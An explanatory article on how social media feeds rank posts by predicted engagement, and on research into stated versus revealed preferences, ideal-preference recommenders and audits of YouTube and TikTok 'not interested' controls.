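# User-steerable feeds and bridging-based ranking: keeping recommenders in line with what people want

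## How a feed ranks posts and why its objective can miss what people want

User-steerable feeds and bridging-based ranking are two families of proposals for changing how social media platforms choose what each person sees. A feed is steerable if its later content measurably changes in the direction a user asked for. Bridging-based ranking favours items that win approval from people who usually disagree. Proponents offer both as corrections to the recommender system, the software that picks a short list of posts or videos from many millions and ranks them.

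A chronological feed needs no recommender. It shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first, and uses no other information about the person. Many large platforms started with this or another simple rule and later switched to ranking posts by predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and watch time. Instagram and Twitter (now X) switched in 2016 and Reddit in 2021, according to Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, which reports on a workshop of people who build these systems.

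### From millions of posts to a ranked list

X published much of its ranking code in March 2023 and more in 2026, so outsiders can follow its process in some detail. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the 2023 version. Each time a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers roughly 1,500 candidate posts. About half come from accounts the user follows. The rest come from strangers, whose posts the system finds through the user's network and through communities with similar tastes. Platforms narrow the pool first because the largest catalogues run to hundreds of millions of items and, as *Agentic AI* (2026) points out, no single model can score all of them for every request.

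A small model then narrows the candidates, and a large neural network evaluates the rest. The network takes in several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will reply, repost, like, click through to the author's profile, watch the video, or react negatively. The system combines those probabilities into one score per post and sorts by score. X has since replaced the network with a transformer, the type of model behind chatbots, but the May 2026 version of its code still ranks posts from followed accounts together with posts from elsewhere.

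Facebook ranks its short videos, called reels, in much the same steps. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system* page, updated in June 2026, describes a lightweight model that selects between 10 and 100 reels, which heavier models then assess. The page lists ten significant predictions. Most concern viewing: how long the user will watch, whether they will finish, and whether they will go on to another reel. Two concern displeasure: whether the user will hide the reel and whether they will ask to see fewer like it. None of the ten is about whether the user will later be glad they watched.

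### The value formula

The step that turns many predictions into one number is the value formula. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is a weight, the number of points the platform assigns to that reaction. The following example uses two posts and two reactions.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with equal weights | Score with replies weighted ten times |
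|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

With equal weights, A ranks first, but B ranks first once a reply is worth more than two likes. The forecasts are the same in both cases, and better forecasting would not settle which order is right. Someone who sees the platform as a place for conversation will want B first, while someone who sees it as a place to find agreeable things may want A. Li and Gao also distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is the platform's judgement about what the feed is for.

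Weights can also be negative. Suppose there is a 0.01 chance that the user will tap "not interested" on post B, and the formula gives that tap a weight of −50. That small chance lowers B's score by 0.5, from 0.54 to 0.04, and puts A first again.

Those magnitudes are realistic. In X's 2023 formula, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. In August 2026 the company released much more code, including its current weights, and the reply weight had dropped to 5.0, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which relayed a TechCrunch report. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each release with an AI model's help, put the penalty for a predicted "not interested" at 43.2 points in August and 55.72 by December. The Knight First Amendment Institute's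 *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted of the first release that platforms adjust such numbers often, so any published set of weights may soon be outdated. The full formula on a large platform is also much longer than the example, often with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments for context.

Adding up weighted predictions is standard industry practice, and *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes the method as transparent. Its drawback is that any reaction can make up for the lack of any other at a fixed rate. Li and Gao think this matters for misinformation. Among posts about the 2024 US election with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on posts linking to low-credibility sites, compared with 46.4% for high-credibility sites. When they rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation, changing the weights did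 little to move exposure away from the low-credibility posts and sometimes moved it toward them. They got better results with a rule that held a post's score down until the model predicted enough replies and quotes.

This is a simulation, and its ranker used 18 features where X's used thousands. It also treats a reply as a sign of reflection, though replies to political posts may not be reflective. But it shows that choosing a formula involves more than choosing its weights.

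### Why platforms rank by engagement

Ziv Epstein, a researcher who studies X's feed, told Stanford HAI that "engagement is easy to measure" (*Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Every session produces a stream of engagement data with no extra work, whereas a platform can survey only a small fraction of its users before the questions become a nuisance. Likes and skips also arrive within seconds of a post appearing, so engineers can train a model on yesterday's behaviour and check its forecasts today.

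Engagement is also tied to revenue, since a platform can sell advertising against its users' attention. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) includes this link in its model of how a platform profits. Recommenders of the mid-2000s aimed mainly at relevance, returning things related to what a user had searched for or viewed. According to *Agentic AI*, YouTube turned away from relevance while it was trying to make its advertising business work at scale, and other platforms made similar moves.

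Money and convenience only partly explain why platforms rank by engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) argues that they do it because it raises retention, the likelihood that users come back over days or longer. On this view, a platform will accept fewer predicted clicks and likes if people return more often as a result. YouTube did so in 2012, when it stopped ranking for clicks alone and began to also count watch time. Clicks fell at first, and retention later rose.

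It can be misleading to speak of *the* objective of a feed, the quantity its builders try to maximise. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a platform can be said to maximise something. The top level is company goals such as daily active users and revenue. Below that are the goals a team pursues over six to twelve months, then the measures used to decide whether to launch a new feature, and finally the predictions inside the value formula. A company can care about retention and still use a formula made mostly of clicks and likes, because nobody can observe next year's retention when ranking a post. It is also hard to work out which weights would improve retention. The workshop's participants knew of no agreed method, since experiments can test only a few of the possible combinations of weights and observational data carry biases that are difficult to remove.

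### How platforms test a change

Most knowledge of these systems comes from A/B tests, in which a platform gives randomly chosen users a changed version of the product and compares them with the rest. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce is caused by the change. Tests to decide on a launch typically run for one or two weeks. Platforms also keep holdout groups, small sets of users who go without a change for months or years, to measure its long-term effects.

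A short test can favour the worse feed, as a two-week test would have done in both of these cases. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month they were more active, with about 0.4% more posts viewed, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group.

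A/B tests are also the main evidence that engagement ranking increases use, as platforms intend. Facebook users whom the company moved to a partly chronological feed in 2018 spent 3% less time there after ten days, and their time was still falling when the test stopped. In a 2020 experiment, the drop averaged 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's long-running chronological group saw about 38% fewer posts a day. Cunningham and colleagues caution that the ranked feed in these comparisons was the full commercial product, with many terms besides engagement, so the tests cannot isolate the effect of engagement alone. Time spent also doesn't show whether people preferred what they saw.

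Researchers usually report effects on attitudes, such as satisfaction or hostility towards political opponents, in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. When answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one SD of the average. Suppose users rate their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and the SD is 20 points. An effect of 0.05 SD is then one point, enough to move a person from the middle of the distribution to about the 52nd percentile. By the usual statistical conventions, reliably detecting an effect that small requires around 6,300 people in each group, compared with 63 for an effect of 0.5 SD.

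The 0.05 figure matters because even large ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarization by less than that over one to six months, according to the workshop's participants. A small average can hide larger effects on some users, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. An A/B test of this kind also changes some viewers' feeds but not their friends', and it gives the people who make the posts little reason to behave differently. A platform-wide change would alter the friends' feeds too and give people a reason to post differently, and these tests cannot measure the consequences.

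### Where engagement misleads, and what else a platform can use

People engage with posts for many reasons besides liking them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and compared their answers with the posts in two of their feeds, one from accounts they followed and one selected by X's algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. According to Stanford HAI, this happens because users engage more with content they disagree with, and the ranking system counts an angry reply as interest. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, had already found that Twitter's ranking amplified hostile posts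 that users said made them feel worse about their political opponents. What people do can differ from what they say they want, and a formula based only on behaviour can't account for the difference.

Publishers can exploit that gap. In 2019 Facebook found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups built around an ethnic or religious identity. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement.

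Platforms know this, and most already rank by more than engagement. To establish what the other signals achieve, the 2024 workshop brought together 18 participants from seven major platforms, three universities and one research institute, along with former employees of an eighth platform. They spent eight hours debating 20 draft propositions. They agreed that ranking by engagement raises retention, and thought other signals could raise it further. One such signal is a quality score, which rates an item the same way for every user, for instance on whether it is informative or spam. Another is a prediction of how a user would answer a survey question about a particular post. Five of the seven platforms were already using such surveys, and more than one had built models to predict the answers. Several platforms had also noticed that posts tend to be of higher quality when the people engaging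 with them differ from one another, which is the idea behind bridging-based ranking. Controls such as "see less like this" were informative about quality, but on most platforms no more than a few percent of users used them.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that better quality scores and wider use of surveys about individual posts were the most promising near-term steps. Some of this has good public support, including the Facebook and YouTube tests on low-quality material. There is less public support for the claim that survey answers improve retention, which rests on what platforms told the workshop in private. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no clear public evidence for it. Also, if platforms use retention to decide which signals are worth having, they will count a change as a failure when it leaves people better off but a little less inclined to open the app.

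Anyone who wants to correct the objective must decide whose judgement to use. Buttons, settings and written instructions rely on the user's own judgement. In a custom feed, a third party writes the selection rule, and the user accepts that party's judgement by choosing the feed. Survey-based ranking uses the answers of a sample of people, which a model then extends to everyone else. Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that people from usually opposed groups approve of, whether or not the person scrolling would have picked them.

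## Revealed, stated and considered preferences

All of these methods depend on some account of what people want, and researchers work with three kinds of preference. A person's revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want. For example, watching cooking videos to the end suggests a preference for them. A stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. A considered preference is what they would want on reflection, which may differ from both their behaviour and their first answer.

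A platform can log behaviour and collect answers, but it cannot record considered preferences. Researchers therefore tend to use stated preferences as a stand-in, as Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) do in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. This is safer when people have thought about their answers. Someone who has spent ten minutes describing the feed they would like has probably reflected more than someone who taps a star rating to close a pop-up.

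Harry Frankfurt drew a related distinction between first-order desires, which simply arise, and second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. A smoker who craves a cigarette and wishes the craving would go away has one of each. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because clicks and watch time carry so little information about them. Brown also accepts a finding from psychology that people construct some preferences only when somebody asks. In Brown's example, a colleague asks a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents whether she always saw herself in law, and only then does she work out that she would rather paint. If the finding is right, a considered preference is sometimes partly a product of the question.

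How people are asked about their preferences also affects how they react to the resulting feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compares feeds built from an interview with feeds built from a structured specification that people completed themselves. Neither kind was more popular overall, but the interview feeds drew stronger reactions, both positive and negative.

### Three hard cases

Suppose someone finishes every short video an app offers and then regrets the evening. A system that learns from watch time will offer more of the same, but the person's judgement the next morning looks like a better guide to what they want. Kim and colleagues found a similar gap among young Americans, who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable news sources in a mock feed. The 20 who were later interviewed attributed the gap to algorithms that prioritise engagement.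 When they built a feed for an invented person, they chose better sources and thought the result more satisfying than a feed that maximised engagement.

The study cannot show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues left out people who didn't have one. They used an invented person to reduce the pressure to look good, but people may be stricter about someone else's reading than about their own. People also sometimes reconsider their regrets. Someone may regret an evening of comedy clips because they feel they should have been working, then decide after thinking about it that they needed the rest.

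A second person thinks it important to follow a war or a famine but scrolls past most reports about it. If the feed dropped the subject because of this behaviour, they would be left ignorant of something they care about. If the platform filled the feed with such reports because they said the subject was important, they would probably scroll past those too, or close the app. On reflection, they may endorse seeing a few good reports a week. Their statement shows that the subject matters to them, and their skipping is useful evidence of how much of it they can take. A survey would help only if it asked the right question, because "did you enjoy this?" and "was this worth seeing?" are likely to get opposite answers.

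Some users ask for documentaries and never watch one. They may have given the answer that sounded best, they may mean it but only open the app when they are tired, or the documentaries on offer may be poor. The viewing record is the same in all three cases. On Brown's account, second-order desires are part of who a person is, even when the person fails to act on them. That is a reason not to dismiss the request after a week of skipped films. After two years, it is less clear whom the recommendations serve.

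None of the three kinds of preference is right for every decision a feed has to make. Treating considered preference as the true standard, with behaviour and statements only as evidence about it, gives discretion to whoever builds the ranking. They have to guess what each user would endorse after more thought, and that guess can easily turn into their own view of what is good for people. Many choices also don't deserve reflection. Nobody needs a settled opinion about which song should play next, and a skip is about the best evidence available for that choice.

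### Whether people can predict what they will like

A more basic objection to stated preferences is that people are poor judges of their own future enjoyment. They tend to overestimate how strongly and for how long events will affect them. In a 2009 experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people predicted their reaction to an event more accurately when told how a stranger had reacted to it than when given information about the event itself. Recommenders use the same principle when they predict one person's reaction from the reactions of many similar people.

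Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested the objection on MovieLens, a film-recommendation site. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the site asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. Members gave 26,020 forecasts, and in 551 cases the same member rated the film at least a day later. The forecasts correlated with the eventual ratings at 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The correlation was 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and between 0.54 and 0.59 for the recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on up to 33 million ratings. Adding the member's forecast to the information the recommenders already had cut the mean squared error of the predictions by 26%.

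When a member later rated two films differently, the member's own forecasts had put them in the right order 72% of the time, compared with 64% to 67% for the trained recommenders, a gap that could be due to chance. On old films with many ratings, the recommenders matched or beat the members.

This is good evidence that people know things about their own tastes that a platform's records lack. Applying it to a social feed takes some caution, because people choose a two-hour film deliberately, and the members who rated a film had usually decided to watch it. A star rating also measures how much someone liked a film, which is closer to enjoyment than to being glad of the time spent. Asking also yields few answers, since members ignored 98.8% of the three million prompts.

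### A model of divided control

If people sometimes act against their own judgement, a platform can harm them unintentionally. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have hoped the host would take the bowl away, whereas refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine. The paper's mathematical model assumes a platform that aims only to benefit its users but can observe only how long they stay.

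Two selves share control of the user's scrolling. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing, which each further item uses up.
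- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another. Once it has had enough, further items in that session are worth nothing to it.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. When it does, the user goes straight to the next item without considering whether to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. The reflective self can decide whether to leave only when an item fails to attract the impulsive self. It also decides whether to open the app, based on a correct estimate of how a typical visit will turn out.

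A session therefore has two parts. The user first sees the items they wanted, 1/(1 − q) of them on average, each with a net value of v − W. They then see p/(1 − p) further items on average because they can't stop, and each of those costs them W. Adding the parts gives two formulas:

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

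When v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items and gains one unit from each. The table shows what happens as the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

From the first row to the third, sessions get 80% longer while the user loses four-fifths of the benefit. In an A/B test judged by time spent, each step would count as an improvement. At p = 0.9, a visit would leave the user four units worse off, so they quit. Sessions are longest just below that, at p = 5/6, where the user sees ten items and gains nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement always leaves the user with exactly zero benefit.

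Suppose instead that the platform makes its content interesting for longer, raising q to 0.9 with p at zero. Sessions again last ten items on average, but the benefit is 10. The platform cannot tell from average session length which kind of feed it has built, because the average is the same in both cases.

In the model, a user can be best off with some moreish items if those items are also more valuable. Problems can also arise without impulsiveness. A long series of tutorials can hold someone's interest for longer than one short video that answers the question, yet be worth less to them.

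Users in the model keep visiting as long as a visit benefits them at all. Even if platforms really pursue retention, as some argue, a platform that checked only whether these users came back could not distinguish a benefit of 1 from a benefit of 5. Real people may cut back gradually as a feed gets worse, which would make retention more informative than it is in the model.

Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit the model to data, and its main simplification is contestable. It treats the reflective self as the real user, so it gives no weight to pleasure that only the impulsive self feels. It also assumes that items don't change what the user wants later. The model does show that a platform with good intentions and plenty of behavioural data still needs some other source of information, such as asking users how long they had meant to stay.

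### Auditing Twitter's feed against users' answers

Milli and colleagues collected that kind of information for Twitter. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension. The extension recorded the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, while an overlay hid them from view. The researchers also obtained the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets, mixed in random order. For each tweet, they answered questions about the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its slant, its hostility and how it made them feel about each side.

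People choose whom to follow, so an angry feed might simply reflect a taste for angry accounts. Comparing the algorithm's set with the chronological one separates the algorithm's effect from that choice. Milli and colleagues preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. They tested 26 outcomes, enough to produce a false positive or two by chance, but all of the significant results survived a strict correction for this.

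| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking, compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

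Except for the 0.06 SD effect for all tweets, these effects are much larger than platforms' effects on broad measures of well-being or polarization, which rarely exceed 0.05 SD. The two kinds of result are compatible because participants judged single tweets right after reading them, and a reaction to one tweet may not last.

Milli and colleagues expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their algorithms for retention and a pleasant feed should bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier, by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Their prediction about emotions was the only one of the five main hypotheses that failed.

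The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to preferences. Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time with the ranked feed. But when Milli and colleagues asked, users only slightly preferred its tweets to the latest ones from accounts they followed, and they liked its political tweets less. Engagement was therefore some guide to what people wanted overall, but it was misleading on politics.

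The participants were online survey workers, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study recorded each feed at only one moment. The algorithm had also partly shaped which accounts they followed, because people tend to follow accounts that appear in their feeds. When GPT-4 rated the tweets' emotions, slant and hostility, the results were broadly the same as with the participants' ratings, so the findings on content don't depend on how these particular people saw the tweets.

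Some kinds of behaviour fit people's stated values better than others. In their 2026 study of X, Epstein and colleagues correlated users' personal values with the values expressed in the posts they acted on, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans for reposts, 0.25 and 0.22 for likes, and −0.07 and 0.06 for replies. Posts from followed accounts also matched users' values fairly well, at 0.30. It may therefore be misleading to blame revealed preference as such, because choosing whom to follow and what to repost is also behaviour, and it fits what people say they value. Replying does not, though X has weighted it much more heavily than liking. The evidence on replies is thin, since they made up under 7% of the 961 actions recorded from 149 people. A preregistered replication by the same researchers largely confirmed the broader mismatch between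 users' values and what the algorithm amplifies, although Republicans now showed a slight match.

### Ranking tweets by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also worked out what a feed based on stated preferences would have looked like, in an exploratory analysis they had not preregistered. Each participant had rated about twenty different tweets. The researchers scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see others like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want to see others like it. They then kept each participant's ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random.

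The resulting feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that reduction came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents, including attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement feed. The two feeds did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

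This counts against the idea that bias comes from impulsive clicking and that asking people what they want will remove it. Earlier research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, which defined groups by race or religion, had supported that idea. It found that ranking by engagement increased exposure to a person's own group, while ranking by stated preferences reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different because people hold it deliberately. If so, some people would still want a one-sided feed after careful thought, and a platform could fully satisfy their considered preferences without improving relations between the two sides.

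The small pool of tweets limits what anyone can conclude. The re-ranking had to take half of about twenty tweets, many of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so there may have been few civil tweets from political opponents to choose from. A platform has thousands of candidates and might find some that users would welcome. Even within this pool, breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards a political out-group made the feed much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. The exercise also used each person's real answers about each tweet, whereas a working platform would have to predict nearly all of them.

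### Recommending what people ideally want to read

Asking people whether they want to see more tweets like this one is still asking about their present wants. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked people about their aspirations and built a recommender from the answers. In a training study, 898 people rated posts about news articles twice on a 100-point scale, once for how much they *actually* wanted to read the article and once for how much they would *ideally* want to. The researchers then trained two sets of models on these ratings to predict a new person's actual and ideal preferences for ten articles from their responses to 42 others.

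The main experiment, also preregistered, had 6,488 participants. Each received one article from a randomly assigned source: the actual-preference models, the ideal-preference models, or a random draw from the ten articles. Both kinds of personalised recommendation did better than the random one on every measure. The main comparison covered the 2,504 people for whom the two sets of models would have recommended different articles. One set was more likely to recommend an article revealing a paternity scandal, and the other an article of personal finance tips.

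| Measure | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (7-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

People were less willing to read the articles they ideally wanted to read and enjoyed them less, but thought they had benefited more from them. A platform that surveyed enjoyment would therefore keep a different recommender from one that surveyed time well spent, although both could say they were following stated preferences.

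Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This kept the two groups comparable, but on a real platform the 60% who turned down the ideal recommendation would have got nothing from it. The comparison may also have favoured the ideal-preference models, because Khambatta and colleagues picked the ten articles partly for the size of the gap between actual and ideal ratings. When they simulated the recommendations on the training data, the ideal-preference choice scored about 15 points higher than the actual-preference choice on ideal ratings, while the actual-preference choice scored only about 4 points higher on actual ratings. A recommender that better predicted what people actually wanted might have been clicked more and enjoyed more, and perhaps made people more willing to return.

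The figures on whether people would return to the service matter most to a company, but they are the weakest part of the case. Willingness to use the service again differed by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale after a single article, and nobody checked whether people did come back. No direct replication seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so whether people would keep opening a feed built around their ideals remains untested.

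## Buttons, topic settings and the option to turn personalised ranking off

Most large platforms already ask users to state some preferences through buttons and menus. These controls require the system to do different things, and a control that works by one standard can fail by another.

Buttons such as "Not interested" and "Show less" give feedback on a single post. The system must infer what the user disliked about it and then show fewer posts like it. The button works if the user then sees fewer such posts than they would have without pressing it. Some may still appear, since pressing it once seldom means the user wants to see none at all.

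A lasting setting applies to a source or a topic. Examples include unfollowing an account, TikTok's keyword filters and YouTube's "Don't recommend channel". The standard is stricter for these settings because the user has named the target. A blocked channel should stay away until the user lifts the block, whatever else they watch. Topic settings are harder to enforce than source settings, because the system has to recognise a gambling video even when its caption doesn't mention gambling. Most such tools only remove content, as *Social Media Feed Elicitation* points out, although newer ones, including written instructions and Meta's interest editor, also let people request content.

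Switching off personalised ranking replaces the objective used to order the feed. When a user moves from a ranked feed to a chronological one, the platform must stop ordering posts by the old formula and must not bring it back until the user asks. The switch can work correctly even if the user finds the new feed dull.

### How a platform interprets a press

Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) describes how Facebook handles "Show more" and "Show less". Pressing either button raises or lowers the score of that post and of similar posts, but it is hard to tell which posts count as similar. In Meta's example, someone who presses "Show less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible may want to see less of the cousin or less about cars.

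People also rarely press these buttons. Meta says that someone who likes or comments on posts every day might use them once a month. Its engineers therefore train a model on plentiful data such as likes and shares, then adjust it with the much smaller set of button presses. One part of the model turns a user's profile and recent activity into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a post's text, images, sound and comments. The model uses both lists to predict whether the user would choose "Show more" or "Show less" for that post.

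Engineers usually train such models by treating an action as a yes and its absence as a no. Here, the model would learn to predict "no" for nearly everyone, because hardly anyone presses either button on a given post. Meta instead trained it to distinguish presses of one button from presses of the other. The model can then make a prediction for any user and any post, even if the user has never pressed either button. One person's press therefore slightly changes other people's feeds. That person's own feed reflects the model's interpretation of the press, which they can't inspect or correct.

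Meta also noticed that users sometimes like a post and then ask to see less of its kind, and suggests that they have seen enough of that content. If so, the two signals don't conflict, because the like is a reaction to one post and the request is about future ones. A ranking formula that counted only likes would show these users more of the same content. Meta gives no figure for how often this happens, and some users may have liked the post only to be polite.

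Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* says that pressing a button changes a short video's ranking score temporarily, but doesn't say for how long. This suits someone who is bored with a subject for now, but not someone who expects the change to last.

### Two audits of YouTube's buttons

The largest independent test of such buttons is *Does this button work?*, a 2022 study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. Five groups saw a "Stop Recommending" button on every YouTube video. In four of these, clicking the button sent YouTube one of the platform's own signals, a different one for each group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In the fifth, a control group, the button sent nothing. The sixth group saw no button.

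Mozilla collected data from 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022, covering about 568 million recommendations. It paired each video a person rejected with every video that YouTube later recommended to them. Research assistants judged 44,434 of those pairs, and Mozilla called a recommendation bad if it was too similar to the rejected video. Mozilla measured each button's effect as the difference between the rate of bad recommendations in that button's group and the rate in the control group.

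*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts, known as sock puppets, instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each of 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then used one method to try to get rid of the topic, repeating it 40 times. Some, for example, looked on the homepage for a video on the topic, pressed "Not interested" and refreshed the page.

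| Button | Mozilla: bad recommendations prevented | Liu and colleagues: change in the topic's share of the homepage |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | −88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | −49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | −77% |
| Dislike | 12% | −45% on watched videos, −30% on recommended ones |

The topic's share rose by 32% for accounts that only refreshed the homepage, so the drops did not come from the topic fading from YouTube's recommendations over time. But the "Not interested" button was the best method in one study and the worst in the other.

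Much of the gap comes from how heavily each study used the buttons. The sock puppets had up to 40 attempts at clearing one topic. Mozilla's 6,147 volunteers rejected 30,314 videos, about five each, on whatever subjects annoyed them. The sock puppets also did nothing else on YouTube during the clean-up, while the volunteers kept watching and may have chosen videos like those they had rejected. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, acknowledges this and adds that one press of a button perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic.

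The studies also counted unwanted videos differently. Liu and colleagues labelled whole channels by topic and checked ten homepage slots right after the last button press. Mozilla judged similarity between individual videos and included recommendations made weeks or months later, both on the homepage and in the sidebar beside a playing video. Mozilla found that feedback had less effect on the sidebar than on the homepage, and Liu and colleagues found no significant effect on the sidebar for any method. The sidebar seems to depend mostly on the video being played.

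TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want* reports that a YouTube spokesperson objected to Mozilla's measure because the controls act on a particular video or channel and don't block an entire topic. The objection is fair, since YouTube never promised to meet that standard. But the sock puppets' results suggest that "Not interested" affects more than the video it is pressed on. After the clean-up, the accounts using it saw nothing from channels whose videos they had pressed it on, and at most a tenth of their recommendations came from other channels on the topic.

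"Don't recommend channel", by contrast, removed nearly everything from the blocked channels, but videos on the topic from channels the account had not blocked still made up between 16% and 24% of the homepage. This may help explain why the button did better in Mozilla's study, where videos similar to a rejected one often came from the same channel. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because *Meager and inadequate*, the study's quantitative chapter, reports that the button was still the most effective when the analysis covered only videos from different channels.

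The channel button worked well as a lasting setting, but not perfectly. With the button, videos from the rejected channel made up 0.1% of later recommendations, compared with 0.4% in the control group. A full block would have left none. Some participants may have gone back to the channel through a search, though Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

Mozilla's results are the better guide to what an ordinary user can expect from pressing a button a few times, because they come from real people and include a randomised control group. Liu and colleagues show what a determined user can achieve on the homepage, but their figures are less precise because each topic's result for a given button is based on five accounts and 50 recommendations.

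### TikTok's "Not interested" button

Both YouTube studies are now more than four years old. A more recent audit covers TikTok, where users mostly watch what the algorithm picks, so their choice of whom to follow has less influence on what they see. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the mobile app on simulated phones and cloned accounts by sending TikTok an existing account's viewing history from a new account. They could then give different instructions to accounts with identical viewing histories.

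Each account first watched 25 videos on one topic (cooking, fitness or sports betting) from TikTok's search results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on its topic and skipping the rest. The chosen topic reached 44.5% of the feed for cooking and betting, and 38% for fitness. In accounts without this history, cooking made up 8.5% of the feed, and fitness and betting made up 1.5% each.

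In a first test on cooking, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to cloned accounts that kept watching them. The share was 16% for clones that skipped them and 4.75% for clones that marked them "Not interested", which was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history. Pressing the button therefore cut cooking videos by 84% compared with continuing to watch them, close to the 88% reduction on YouTube's homepage, which took similarly persistent use.

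Kaplan and colleagues ran the comparison five times for each topic and got a less consistent result. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs, and the other five showed no significant difference. Skipping alone made the topic less common in every run, so the button often speeds up a change that skipping would have caused anyway.

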